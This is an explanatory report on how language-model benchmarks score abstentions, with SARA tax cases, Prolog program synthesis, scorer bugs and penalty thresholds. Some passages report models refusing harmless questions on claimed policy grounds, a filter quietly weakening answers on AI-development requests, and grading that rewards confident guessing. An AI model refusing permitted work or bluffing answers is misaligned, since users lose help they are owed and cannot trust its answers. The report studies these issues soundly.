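# Scoring abstentions as errors in language model evaluation: coverage and reliability in direct answering and program synthesis

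## Three outcomes: correct, incorrect and no usable answer

Researchers test a language model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers, and usually report its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. Every other outcome counts as an error, whether the model gives a wrong answer or no usable answer. An answer is missing or unusable when the model declines, when its reply contains no readable answer, or when it writes a program to compute the answer and the program does not run. The distinction matters to people who act on the output. A taxpayer who files a wrong figure may have to pay a penalty, whereas one who gets no figure will go to an accountant. The distinction matters most when researchers ask models for programs instead of answers, because a program can fail in ways that a direct answer cannot.

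### One question, two ways of answering

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 6,232 questions on taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law. One example from it is an invented tax case. Alice and Harold married in 1992 and had a son in 2000. Harold died in February 2016, and Alice has continued to maintain the family home, where her son lives with her. In 2017 she had a gross income of $236,422, took the standard deduction, and paid six people $5,012 each for a few weeks of farm work. How much tax does she have to pay for 2017? The reference answer is $68,844.

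Getting to that figure takes several steps. Harold died recently enough for Alice to count as a surviving spouse, so the tax brackets for married couples apply to her. She also owes federal unemployment tax because she paid wages. That tax is 6% of $30,072, or $1,804, and the remaining $67,040 is income tax.

A researcher can ask a model the question in two ways. In direct answering, the model receives the statutes, the facts and the question, and states the amount itself, with or without written reasoning. In program synthesis, it receives the same text but writes a program that calculates the amount when run.

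The programs here are in Prolog, a language in which the programmer writes facts and rules without specifying the steps for applying them. For example, a fact might state that Harold died in 2016, and a rule that a person is a surviving spouse if their husband or wife died in one of the two preceding years and some further conditions hold. The model does the reading, and the solver, SWI-Prolog, does the inference and arithmetic. Given the facts, the rules and the query `tax('Alice', 2017, Tax)`, the solver works backwards from the query, looking for rules that would answer it and then for facts that satisfy those rules, until it finds a value for the tax or has nothing left to try.

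Alice's case comes from the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA), a dataset built from US federal tax law that Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme introduced in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020). They took nine sections of the Internal Revenue Code, covering topics such as tax rates, marital status, dependents, deductions and employment, and cut them down until the text was self-contained. For each subsection they wrote two short cases by hand, one where it applies and one where it does not, which gave 276 yes-or-no questions. They then made 100 more cases by combining pairs of the earlier ones and removing the contradictions. The answer to each of these is an amount of tax.

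The 100 amount questions are the harder test because guessing rarely gives the right answer. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) uses only these questions and reports that a system answering $0 every time would get 5 right.

Holzenberger and colleagues also translated the statutes and the cases into Prolog by hand, and the solver answers every case correctly from that translation. The text supplied with a SARA question therefore always suffices to answer it, and a model that declines has failed to find an answer that the text supports. However, the answers hold only under the edited statutes, so "correct" on SARA means only that an answer matches the reference. OpenAI overlooked this in March 2023, when it used a SARA case to demonstrate GPT-4. The model arrived at $10,597.68, in agreement with SARA's $10,598. In *OpenAI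 Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) restored a subsection that the editing had removed, which contains the reduced rates for 2018 to 2025. GPT-4 then gave $6,216.72, which is what the couple would have owed under the real law.

### Counting the outcomes

For Alice's question, $68,844 is a correct answer. An incorrect answer is a usable answer that does not match the reference, such as the $67,040 that results from leaving out the unemployment tax. Blair-Stanek and colleagues found that GPT-4 ignored this tax in two of the SARA cases. An abstention is any outcome that gives no usable answer, whether the model declined or its output failed. For example, if the model's program lacks a closing bracket, the solver prints an error message instead of an amount.

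Suppose a system faces *n* questions and gets *c* of them correct and *w* wrong, with *a* abstentions, so that *n* = *c* + *w* + *a*. Three rates follow from these counts:

- Coverage is the share of all questions that receive a usable answer, (*c* + *w*)/*n*.
- Selective accuracy is the share of usable answers that are correct, *c*/(*c* + *w*). "Reliability" is a looser word for the same thing.
- End-to-end accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of all questions, *c*/*n*. Abstentions sit in the denominator and so count as errors.

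Multiply the first two and the number of usable answers cancels:

$$\frac{c+w}{n}\times\frac{c}{c+w}=\frac{c}{n}$$

End-to-end accuracy is coverage times selective accuracy, provided the system gives at least one usable answer. If it abstains on everything, its coverage is zero and its selective accuracy is undefined.

If a system answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on 40, its coverage is 60% and its selective accuracy is 50/60, or 83.3%. Their product, the end-to-end accuracy, is 50%. A second system that answers every question and gets half of them wrong has the same end-to-end accuracy, but its selective accuracy is only 50%, so any answer it gives is less likely to be correct. In general, an end-to-end accuracy of 50% is compatible with any coverage from 50% to 100%, with selective accuracy falling from 100% to 50% as coverage rises, so neither can be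 calculated from end-to-end accuracy alone.

### Declining and failing

"Abstention" usually has a narrower sense. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines it as the refusal to answer a query, typically with some form of "I don't know". The survey excludes replies that ignore or reframe the question, and classes them as failures to follow instructions. A crashed program would hardly qualify under this definition. Dou and colleagues instead define an abstention as an output that the scorer cannot use. Their two examples are Prolog that does not execute and direct answers that the scorer cannot parse.

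Declared abstentions and failed outputs both leave the user without an answer. In a declared abstention, the model outputs a refusal or a statement such as "I don't know". A failed output is an unintended abstention in the form of unparsable text, a program that does not run, or a timeout.

Declared abstentions occur in direct answering on SARA. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues put the 100 amount questions to GPT-4 in 2023, it abstained on two on the grounds that it needed more information. That reason was wrong both times, since the SARA text is always sufficient. Of the other 98 answers, 31 were within a dollar of the reference, so *c* = 31, *w* = 67 and *a* = 2 in the notation above. Failed outputs are far more common when models write programs.

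It can be hard to tell a declared abstention from a programming error. For immigration appeals, Dou and colleagues' prompt supplies a routine for the model to put at the end of its program. The routine catches calls to rules or facts that the program never defined. If the name exists but takes a different number of arguments, the routine prints a message about a programming error. If the name does not exist, it reports a lack of information. The second message looks like a declared abstention, but a misspelled rule name would also trigger it. In either case, the program prints neither of the two verdicts that the scorer accepts.

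Jurayj and colleagues consider the system to have refused to answer if the program does not run and produce output in the proper format, or is still running after 10 seconds. Mistakes on a tax return can be expensive, so they want an assistant that recognises when it is too uncertain to give advice, and they regard program execution as a simple way to get it to refuse. A crash and an "I don't know" have the same consequence for the taxpayer, who can still turn to a professional. A wrong amount is worse because the taxpayer may well file it. They attribute the refusal to the system, meaning the model and the solver together, which is easier to defend than attributing it to the model alone.

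The objection to calling a crash a refusal is that a crash is not a sign of doubt. A missing bracket can crash a program that interprets the tax code correctly, while a program that misinterprets it can run without an error. Suppose that all 40 abstentions in the earlier example, which also had 50 correct answers and 10 incorrect ones, were crashes. If the crashes were random, so that the crashed programs would have been right as often as the others, repairing them would have yielded about 33 more correct answers and 7 more incorrect ones, and the crashes mostly prevented correct answers. If all 40 programs would have given wrong amounts, the crashes spared the user those errors. Calling the crashes refusals suggests the second case, but the counts are the same in both, so they alone give no reason to prefer it.

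Dou and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how often the code alone is at fault. They sorted errors by type in hard cases where three leading models had failed at every attempt with Prolog. On SARA's amount questions, low-level programming errors unrelated to reasoning made up 6% of the errors when the prompt included worked examples, and none when it did not. This suggests that on tax questions the models mostly picked the wrong rule or encoded the wrong facts. On immigration appeals with worked examples, the figure was 42%. But the tally does not separate programs that crashed from programs that ran and gave a wrong result, so it does not show what the crashed programs would have answered.

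All this concerns programs that a model writes to obtain an answer. The taxpayer never sees the Prolog and would be just as happy with a correct amount from direct answering. In an ordinary coding benchmark, the program is the product. The model receives a specification, and the benchmark runs the resulting code against a set of tests. A program that does not run there is defective work, so counting it as an error needs no special defence. Dou and colleagues also tried models specialised for coding, but their benchmark still scored the answers about tax or baggage fees that the code was written to produce.

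### The reject option

The idea that a machine should sometimes withhold its answer is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, applied statistical decision theory to machines that read printed characters, where worn print or noise in the device can make a letter ambiguous. One aim Chow considered was to minimize the error rate for a given rejection rate. In 1970 Chow assigned a penalty to rejecting. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, restate the resulting rule in modern terms: withhold the answer if the expected loss of the best available answer exceeds the penalty for rejecting. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, the machine should answer only when it is at least 80% sure.

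Allowing a model to abstain became known as the reject option. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) survey the field that grew from it and distinguish two kinds of rejection, both made because a mistake is likely. Ambiguity rejection occurs when the model cannot determine which answer goes with a familiar kind of input, and novelty rejection occurs when the input is too unlike anything in the training data.

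El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" and described it as essentially a trade-off between coverage and risk. If every error counts the same, risk is the error rate among the accepted answers, or one minus selective accuracy. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to deep networks. The user sets a tolerable error rate, and the network rejects as many inputs as needed to stay below it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the network's five best guesses would omit the right label only 2% of the time, while the network still answered for almost 60% of the test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trained a network and its reject option together.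 *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) applies the same definitions of coverage and risk to forecasts.

A selective classifier pairs a part that produces answers with a selection function that decides, for each input, whether to release the answer. *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* words the output as "I don't know" when the answer is withheld. A model whose programs sometimes crash fits this scheme well enough, with the solver acting as the selection function. Coverage and selective accuracy mean the same for it as for Chow's character reader, since their definitions do not depend on why an answer is missing. To be worth having, however, a reject option must also select answers according to their risk of error. Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy does this whether the designer fixes the penalty for rejecting, the highest tolerable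 risk or the lowest acceptable coverage. A solver that stops at a missing bracket has not estimated any risk, so it takes an experiment to show whether its rejections fall on the answers most likely to be wrong.

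## Sorting raw outputs into the three outcomes

A script produces the counts *c*, *w* and *a*. It looks for an answer or a program in the text a language model returns and decides whether the answer is correct, incorrect or missing. The script's rules can matter more than the choice of model. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found that a single setting could change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

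### The steps in order

In direct answering, the script first locates the answer span, the part of the reply that holds the final answer. The model is usually prompted to mark this span with a tag or a fixed phrase. The script then parses the span, for example by converting "$68,844.00" to a number or a sentence about an appeal to one of two verdicts, and compares the result with the reference to classify the answer as correct or incorrect. If the reply has no answer span, or the span contains nothing the script can parse, the outcome is an abstention. It is a declared abstention if the span contains "I don't know" and a failed output otherwise.

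Scoring program synthesis takes more steps than scoring direct answers, so an output can fail in more places. The script finds the code block, loads or compiles the program, runs the query under a time limit, checks that the output has the right format (a single amount, say) and compares it with the reference. If any step before the comparison fails, the script records a failed output. A program that applies the wrong tax bracket but still prints an amount gives an incorrect answer.

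A Prolog program can produce error messages on loading and still answer the query, so the script has to check what the query prints. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public benchmarks in which models apply written rules to cases, including Dou and colleagues' benchmark, which comes with a reference program for each question. Three of the reference programs that Xiao and Cai ran produced error messages on loading, but the query still printed an answer and the scorer accepted it.

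Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DATALOGBENCH*, tested six models on 136 tasks in Datalog, a simpler relative of Prolog. They used Soufflé, a Datalog system that checks the whole program before running any of it. When the models wrote a program in one go, 27.2% of the attempts failed to compile, most often because the program used a relation that the model had invented but not properly declared. Prolog requires no such declarations, so the same mistake can cause an abstention in Datalog but go unnoticed in Prolog.

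Scorers also differ in how close an amount has to be to count as correct. Jurayj and colleagues require a match to the nearest dollar, and Dou and colleagues allow a difference of one dollar. LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal tasks that includes SARA's amount questions, allows an error of about 10%. On Alice's question, where the correct amount is $68,844, an answer of $67,040, which leaves out the unemployment tax, would count as correct under a 10% tolerance.

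### When the script misreads the answer

LegalBench's scorer had a worse problem than a loose tolerance. It deletes every decimal point before it looks for a number, so "$259,487.13" becomes 25,948,713. The reference in that case is $259,487, and the scorer rejects the answer. It would accept "$2,594.87", a hundredth of the right amount, because the digits match once the point has gone. The scorer then accepts the parsed number *ŷ* against the reference *y* if

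$$\left|\frac{\hat{y}}{y+0.1}-1\right|<0.1$$

When the reference is zero, *ŷ* would have to lie between 0.09 and 0.11 to count as correct. No whole number does, so no model can get credit for the four test questions where the taxpayer owes nothing.

Xiao and Cai collected one response to each of the 96 test questions from each of three models and scored the same responses against the same references with the original scorer and a repaired one. The repair raised the number of accepted answers from 8 to 91 for Haiku 5.5, from 9 to 87 for GPT6 Luna and from 8 to 88 for Gemma 4 31B, gains of 81 to 86 percentage points. It also moved Luna from first place to last. Most of the gain comes from keeping the decimal point, and accepting an exact zero adds four answers per model.

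Sorting responses into three outcomes would not have exposed this fault. Every response contained a readable amount, so all three models had 100% coverage before and after the repair. The fault affected only their selective accuracy, which was 8% or 9% when it should have been above 90%. Misread numbers are indistinguishable from a model's mistakes, so they are less likely than a long list of abstentions to prompt someone to check the outputs.

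Extracting the wrong span can also cause scoring errors. In RuleArena Tax, a benchmark of 300 tax returns, the parser takes the first amount that follows a phrase about tax owed or overpaid. One response that Xiao and Cai examined said early on that the total tax owed was $0 because payments had covered it, and ended with an overpayment of $16,387. The parser took the $0, so the scorer counted the response as incorrect, even though its final figure matched the reference, which Xiao and Cai had corrected for an unrelated error.

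Some scripts have a fallback for replies without a marked answer. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), a study of models that debate multiple-choice questions, used a fallback that takes the last valid letter in the text. With it switched off, only 957 of 1,620 debates still had a full set of labels, and 55 of those 957 changed category. Such a fallback turns abstentions into answers, including some that the model never gave.

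The effect of the extraction rule varies widely between models, so a rule that has worked on several may still fail on another. Berriche and colleagues found that the choice of rule affected eight of their ten models, with a median gap of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on ARC-Challenge, a science test, simple pattern matching almost never failed to find an answer for most models, but failed 97.6% of the time for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

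A response that breaks the required format is harder to classify when a human reader could still see the answer. In another of Xiao and Cai's experiments, GPT6 Luna once gave the correct amount in prose but left out the JSON object that the prompt required. They rejected the response, which is right if another program has to read the output, because the program would receive nothing it can use. A taxpayer reading the reply, however, could use the answer. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks was designed to test format compliance, so their evaluation software uses a language model to extract the answer whatever its layout.

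### Questions that vanish from the denominator

After classing an output as missing, the script must still count the question in the total. The evaluator for ConditionalQA, a benchmark of questions about policy documents, instead skips any question without a prediction. Xiao and Cai showed the effect by submitting the reference answers as predictions. The score stayed at 100% when they left out one of the 285 answers, but fell by a point when they answered that question wrongly.

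They then ran three models on all 285 questions. Some replies broke the required JSON format and so left no prediction. Counting those as zero lowered two of the three scores:

| Model | Questions with a prediction | Coverage | Original score | Score over all 285 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 285 | 100% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT6 Luna | 261 | 91.6% | 52.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 232 | 81.4% | 58.0% | 47.2% |

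The last column is coverage times the original score. The evaluator had in effect been reporting selective accuracy (with some partial credit) as end-to-end accuracy, so Gemma appeared level with Haiku even though it had answered 53 fewer questions.

Excluding missing answers does little harm when there are few of them. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes empty replies, refusals and anything else without an extractable answer, but these made up only 71 of 102,048 responses. Counting missing answers as errors can also mislead. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of how models cope with compressed text, counts them this way. On one set of science and mathematics questions, its parser found an answer in 49% of the longer replies from Gemma-4-E4B and 88% of the shorter ones, so part of the apparent gain from brevity came from the parser finding more answers.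 The study therefore reports no gain in accuracy where the parser found an answer in fewer than 95% of the baseline replies.

### Replies that contain no single answer

Scoring scripts differ in how they handle outputs that do not end in a single answer. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to check their reasoning and to abstain when they could not answer. Its script puts each output into one of three classes: a substantive answer, an explicit "I don't know", or invalid. An output is invalid if the answer is empty or unparsable, if the tags around it are malformed, if it contains several conflicting answers, or if it mixes an answer with an abstention. "I don't know, but probably $68,844" is therefore invalid, so a model cannot get credit for either part of a hedged answer. The script reads only the final answer span, so doubts expressed in the reasoning do not count as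 an abstention.

In this report's terms, the "I don't know" class consists of declared abstentions, and the invalid class consists of failed outputs. Huang and colleagues count neither class toward coverage.

In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort replies into four classes for a benchmark in which some questions have no supported answer: answers, "don't know" replies, refusals on policy grounds and parse errors. They prompt the model to state its decision, which is one of the first three, on a labelled line. If a reply contains text but no decision line, their strict parser treats it as an attempted answer and, if necessary, takes its last line as the answer. Only an empty reply is sure to be classed as a parse error.

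The two rules can give very different selective accuracies for the same model. In the earlier example of 50 correct answers, 10 incorrect ones and 40 abstentions, suppose the 40 abstentions were rambling text without any tags. Huang and colleagues' rule would count them as invalid, and selective accuracy would stay at 83.3%. Meng and colleagues' rule would count them as incorrect (unless a last line happened to be right), and selective accuracy would fall to 50%. End-to-end accuracy would be 50% under both rules. Treating the text as invalid seems better for measuring how far to trust the answers, since nobody would act on a reply without a recognizable answer.

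Meng and colleagues also tested how much their parser affected the scores by rescoring the same outputs with a more lenient version, which tolerates changes in capitalisation and punctuation and recognises a few stock refusal phrases. The scores were identical for eight of the nine models. FLAN-T5-Large's score rose from 0.083 to 0.129 because the lenient parser cleaned up its answers, while its parse error rate stayed the same. This check is useful because it requires no new outputs, but it won't reveal faults that both parsers share.

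Huang and colleagues fix their extraction rules before the evaluation, and the rules cannot use the reference answers. This matters because a scorer that searches a reply for the expected text can give credit to a wrong answer. In one office task that Xiao and Cai tested, an agent has to tell three managers what their equipment will cost and whether it fits the budget. The scorer looks only for the expected totals, and it gave full marks to replies that reversed every budget judgment.

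A program can also produce conflicting answers without showing them. A Prolog query may have several solutions, and a script may print only one. Xiao and Cai found conflicting solutions in a reference program for one of SARA's yes-or-no cases, where the question was whether a couple owed $7,208. The program omitted the lower limits of the tax brackets, so it could derive $7,208, $5,820 and $964 for the same return. It correctly answered yes because it checked only whether $7,208 was among the amounts it could derive. On an amount question, the printed answer would depend on the order of the rules. A script that requests all solutions can treat a disagreement between them as a failed output, like two final answers in prose.

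A reply that is cut off before it gives a final answer counts as an abstention. Suppose a model working on Alice's case reaches its limit on tokens, the units of text in a reply, just after calculating her income tax of $67,040. A script that falls back on the last number would mark the reply incorrect, although the model was about to add the unemployment tax.

### Timeouts and empty output

A program that exceeds the time limit counts as an abstention, because the user gets no answer whether the program is stuck in an endless loop or just needs another second. Jurayj and colleagues treat timeouts this way, with a 10-second limit. Li and colleagues allow each run 30 seconds and record a timed-out program as compiled but incorrect. That suits a benchmark where the program is the intended output, but the share of programs that compile then differs from coverage because it includes programs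 that timed out.

Li and colleagues report timeouts separately. Of 9,792 attempts, 27.2% did not compile, 14.8% compiled but gave wrong results, 0.8% timed out and 0.2% contained no program, which leaves 57.0% correct. Counting timeouts as abstentions gives a coverage of 71.8% and a selective accuracy of 79.4%. Counting them as wrong answers lowers selective accuracy to 78.5%. The choice hardly matters here because timeouts were rare, but it would matter more for programs that search through many possibilities. Whether a program times out also depends on the computer's speed, so Li and colleagues let people with much slower machines raise the limit.

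Li and colleagues count a program as wrong if it runs but returns an empty list when the correct answer is not empty. One Datalog task asks which Java files import a certain software library. GPT 5.6 Sol wrote a program that was right except that it swapped the two arguments of a text-search function. The program therefore checked whether each file's import name occurred inside the library's name, found no match, and returned an empty list. Counting this as wrong is reasonable because a user would take the empty list to mean that no file imports the library.

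Blank output counts as an answer only if the task gives it a meaning. It has none on a tax question that asks for an amount, so a program that prints nothing has abstained, while one that prints 0 has answered that no tax is due. ConditionalQA similarly treats an empty list of answers, but not a missing prediction, as the correct response to an unanswerable question.

### Refusals and safety filters

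A policy refusal leaves the user without an answer, so it is a declared abstention, but it should have its own column because it is not an admission of ignorance. Meng and colleagues found that the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B claimed a policy restriction on 67% of their questions, many of them harmless. If they had counted these refusals as "don't know", the model would have looked cautious. When they switched to a prompt that asked only for an answer and did not mention refusal, the model's score rose from 0.157 to 0.234, so the original prompt had helped to produce the refusals.

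Safety filters outside the model make outputs harder to sort because they can block a question before the model receives it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with such filters in June 2026. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that most testers used the API, where a flagged prompt produced a refusal instead of an answer. They could score the task as a failure or have another model, Claude Opus 4.8, try it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts automatically. The switch appeared only in a separate log, so testers who did not search it would have credited Fable 5 with answers from Opus 4.8.

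The right outcome depends on what the score is meant to describe. For the product without a fallback, a blocked prompt is an abstention. With a fallback, the user gets an answer that is correct or incorrect, but the score then describes the two models together. For Fable 5 alone, blocked prompts are missing results, and a score for the model's ability has to state how many there were. Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, describes the fallback to an Opus model. According to the online summary jc-aiwiki's *claude fable 5 mythos 5*, most of the results in the card are for Mythos 5, the version without these filters, and Fable 5 scores slightly lower wherever a filter intervenes. Reporting results for Mythos 5 avoids the problem of scoring blocked prompts, but most customers do not use that model.

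Fable 5 briefly had a further safeguard that, without telling the user, made the model less effective at requests about developing advanced language models. Testers could not have recorded these interventions, and a scorer would have attributed the resulting failures to the model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and its later announcement that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic also promised that the API would return a reason for each refusal, which would let a script count blocked prompts separately.

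These reports already include abstentions on ordinary factual questions. According to Anthropic's system card for a later model, Mythos 5.1, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

### Faults in the test itself

The evaluation setup causes some missing answers. RedSage-Bench, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, stops a reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, and its reasoning contains line breaks, so the benchmark cut it off before it answered and received empty outputs. Removing the stop rule, allowing enough tokens for the reasoning to finish and removing the reasoning before extracting the answer raised the model's score by 85.9 points. In another test, a token limit alone lowered one model's score by 81 points.

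Counting an empty output of this kind as an abstention would be a mistake, even though it fits the definition. It is more sensible to repair the test and run it again. When Meng and colleagues had trouble with the software that feeds questions to a model in batches, they discarded the partial results and restarted the affected runs from the first question.

Repeating a run is legitimate only if the fault would have occurred whatever the model wrote. Otherwise the model gets another attempt at only the questions it failed. If 40% of a model's programs crash at random, rerunning the crashed ones will reduce the figure to 16%, although the model is no better than before. Xiao and Cai therefore did not ask for a new response when a model gave an invalid one. When it is unclear whether the model caused the fault, as when a session hangs, researchers can at least avoid deciding case by case by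 setting a limit on retries in advance. Li and colleagues did this for coding agents, which are models that can run and revise their own programs, and gave a zero to two sessions that still timed out.

### A decision table and a hand audit

For a test meant to measure how often users get an answer and how much they can trust it, these rules fit in a short table.

| What happens | Outcome |
|---|---|
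| The model says that it does not know or will not answer | Declared abstention, with policy refusals in a separate column |
| The reply has no final answer or no code block | Failed output |
| The reply stops before the final answer | Failed output if the token limit is part of the test conditions, otherwise repair and rerun |
| The reply or the program gives conflicting answers | Failed output |
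| The program does not compile, or exceeds the time limit | Failed output |
| The program reports an error but prints a usable answer | Correct or incorrect |
| The program prints nothing | Failed output, unless an empty result is a possible answer |
| A safety filter blocks the prompt | Abstention by the product, in a separate column |
| Another model answers a blocked prompt | Correct or incorrect, for the two models together |
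| The solver, network or test software fails | No outcome: repair and rerun |
| A readable answer differs from the reference | Incorrect |

The script that applies the table needs testing too. An easy test is to submit the reference answers as if a model had written them. LegalBench's scorer accepts only 92 of the 96 reference answers, which reveals the fault with zeros. The test doesn't reveal the fault with decimal points, because the reference answers are in whole dollars, so it should also include the same amounts written with cents, commas and dollar signs.

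After that, someone has to read real outputs. In *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, GPT-4o compared 100 extracted answers with the original replies and flagged five as doubtful. A person then read those five and ten of the others, and found one ambiguous case and one clear error, where the model had changed its answer halfway through and the extractor had missed the change. The benchmark reports an extraction accuracy of 98–99%. That figure relies heavily on GPT-4o, because finding no clear error in ten unflagged answers is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 26% among all the unflagged answers.

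*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) used human annotators to check answers that a language model had extracted, with an agreement of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The study then corrected its scores for the remaining errors using prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines a small hand-checked sample with the full set of automatic results.

With 100 questions, as in SARA, a person can read every failed output. For each one, they should note the step at which it failed, whether the model or the test was at fault, and whether the raw text contains an answer that a user could have acted on. It is best to do this without seeing the reference answer, since knowing it makes it tempting to read an answer into a muddled reply. If the parser was at fault, the repaired parser has to score all the outputs again, even those that seemed fine. The person should also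 sample the answers that the script marked incorrect, because an audit limited to failed outputs would miss any correct answers that the script rejected. LegalBench's scorer rejected between 78 and 83 such answers from each of Xiao and Cai's models.

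## Choosing what an abstention scores

After a script counts the correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions, researchers have to decide how to score each outcome. They disagree mainly about abstentions, and the rule they choose for these can reverse a ranking even when the outputs stay the same.

Take the two systems from the first section, which both answered 50 of 100 questions correctly. The cautious one got 10 wrong and abstained on 40, while the other answered everything and got 50 wrong. The usual rules score them as follows, if the questions have yes-or-no answers:

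| Rule | Cautious system | System that always answers | When it pays to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count abstentions as wrong | 50% | 50% | Always |
| Exclude abstentions | 83.3% | 50% | Only on the surest questions |
| Replace abstentions with random guesses | 70% (expected) | 50% | When the answer is likelier to be right than a coin toss |
| Abstentions score 0, incorrect answers lose 1 point | 40 points | 0 points | When the answer is more than 50% likely to be right |
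| Report coverage and selective accuracy separately | 60% and 83.3% | 100% and 50% | Depends on the reader |

Counting abstentions as wrong gives end-to-end accuracy, and excluding them gives selective accuracy. Excluding them rewards extreme caution, because another answer raises the average only if it is more likely to be right than the answers already given. A system therefore gets its highest expected score by answering only the question it is most confident about.

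Replacing an abstention with a random guess gives it, on average, half a point on a yes-or-no question and a quarter of a point on a question with four options. On SARA's amount questions, this is practically the same as scoring the abstention as an error, because a random guess is almost never right.

Reporting two numbers separately avoids putting a value on abstentions, but it doesn't produce a ranking. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that any single score over all questions has to value an abstention relative to correct and incorrect answers. End-to-end accuracy treats an abstention as an incorrect answer, while the share of all questions answered incorrectly treats it as a correct one. The difference between those two figures, the fourth rule in the table, values an abstention midway between a correct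 and an incorrect answer.

### The answer threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an incorrect answer loses λ points. This λ is the penalty. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, a system that gives it can expect to score

$$p-\lambda(1-p)$$

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only if this is positive, which means

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

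A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Suppose a model working on Alice's tax case is 60% confident that she owes $68,844. With a penalty of 1, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. With a penalty of 3, the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain.

Chow's rule for rejecting unclear characters is the same rule on another scale. In the earlier example, a correct answer scored 0, a rejection −0.2 and an error −1, so the machine had to be 80% sure to answer. Adding 0.2 to each score and dividing by 0.2 gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a rejection and −4 for an error. With an error penalty of 4, the machine must be at least 4/5 sure to answer, which is the same 80% threshold.

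The formula also covers scoring an abstention as a random guess. On yes-or-no questions, this rule sets the threshold at 50%, as does a penalty of 1, so the third and fourth rules in the table always rank systems in the same order. With *k* options, the equivalent penalty is 1/(*k* − 1).

If λ = 0, the threshold is 0, so any answer with a nonzero chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Reporting only end-to-end accuracy is equivalent to setting λ = 0.

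The formula assumes that the system's estimate of *p* is accurate. A model that estimates *p* at 90% but is right only 60% of the time will answer under a penalty of 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. The formula also covers only deliberate abstentions. A program with a missing bracket crashes whatever the penalty is. The penalty can still influence how developers handle the crash, because at λ = 0 they gain by having the system fall back on any guess.

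### Does binary grading teach models to guess?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the case of λ = 0 to explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence. They first argue that a model trained to learn the statistics of text will make mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this training.

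Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, and the second part of the argument explains why this has only partly worked. Most benchmarks use binary grading, in which a correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right. Developers compare models and training methods by these scores, so over time they favour models that guess, much as exams without negative marking favour students who leave nothing blank.

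"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards to find out how common binary grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of these was SWE-bench, where a model has to repair real software and gets the same score for admitting uncertainty as for a broken repair. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors, so it may also favour guessing over abstaining.

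The same group published a revised argument in *Nature* with new experiments. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | No answer | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
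| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21.1% |

End-to-end accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although almost four in five of o4-mini's answers are wrong. If each error loses λ points, GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 − 20.8λ and o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8λ. The two models tie when λ is about 0.08, so deducting even a tenth of a point per error puts GPT-5-mini ahead.

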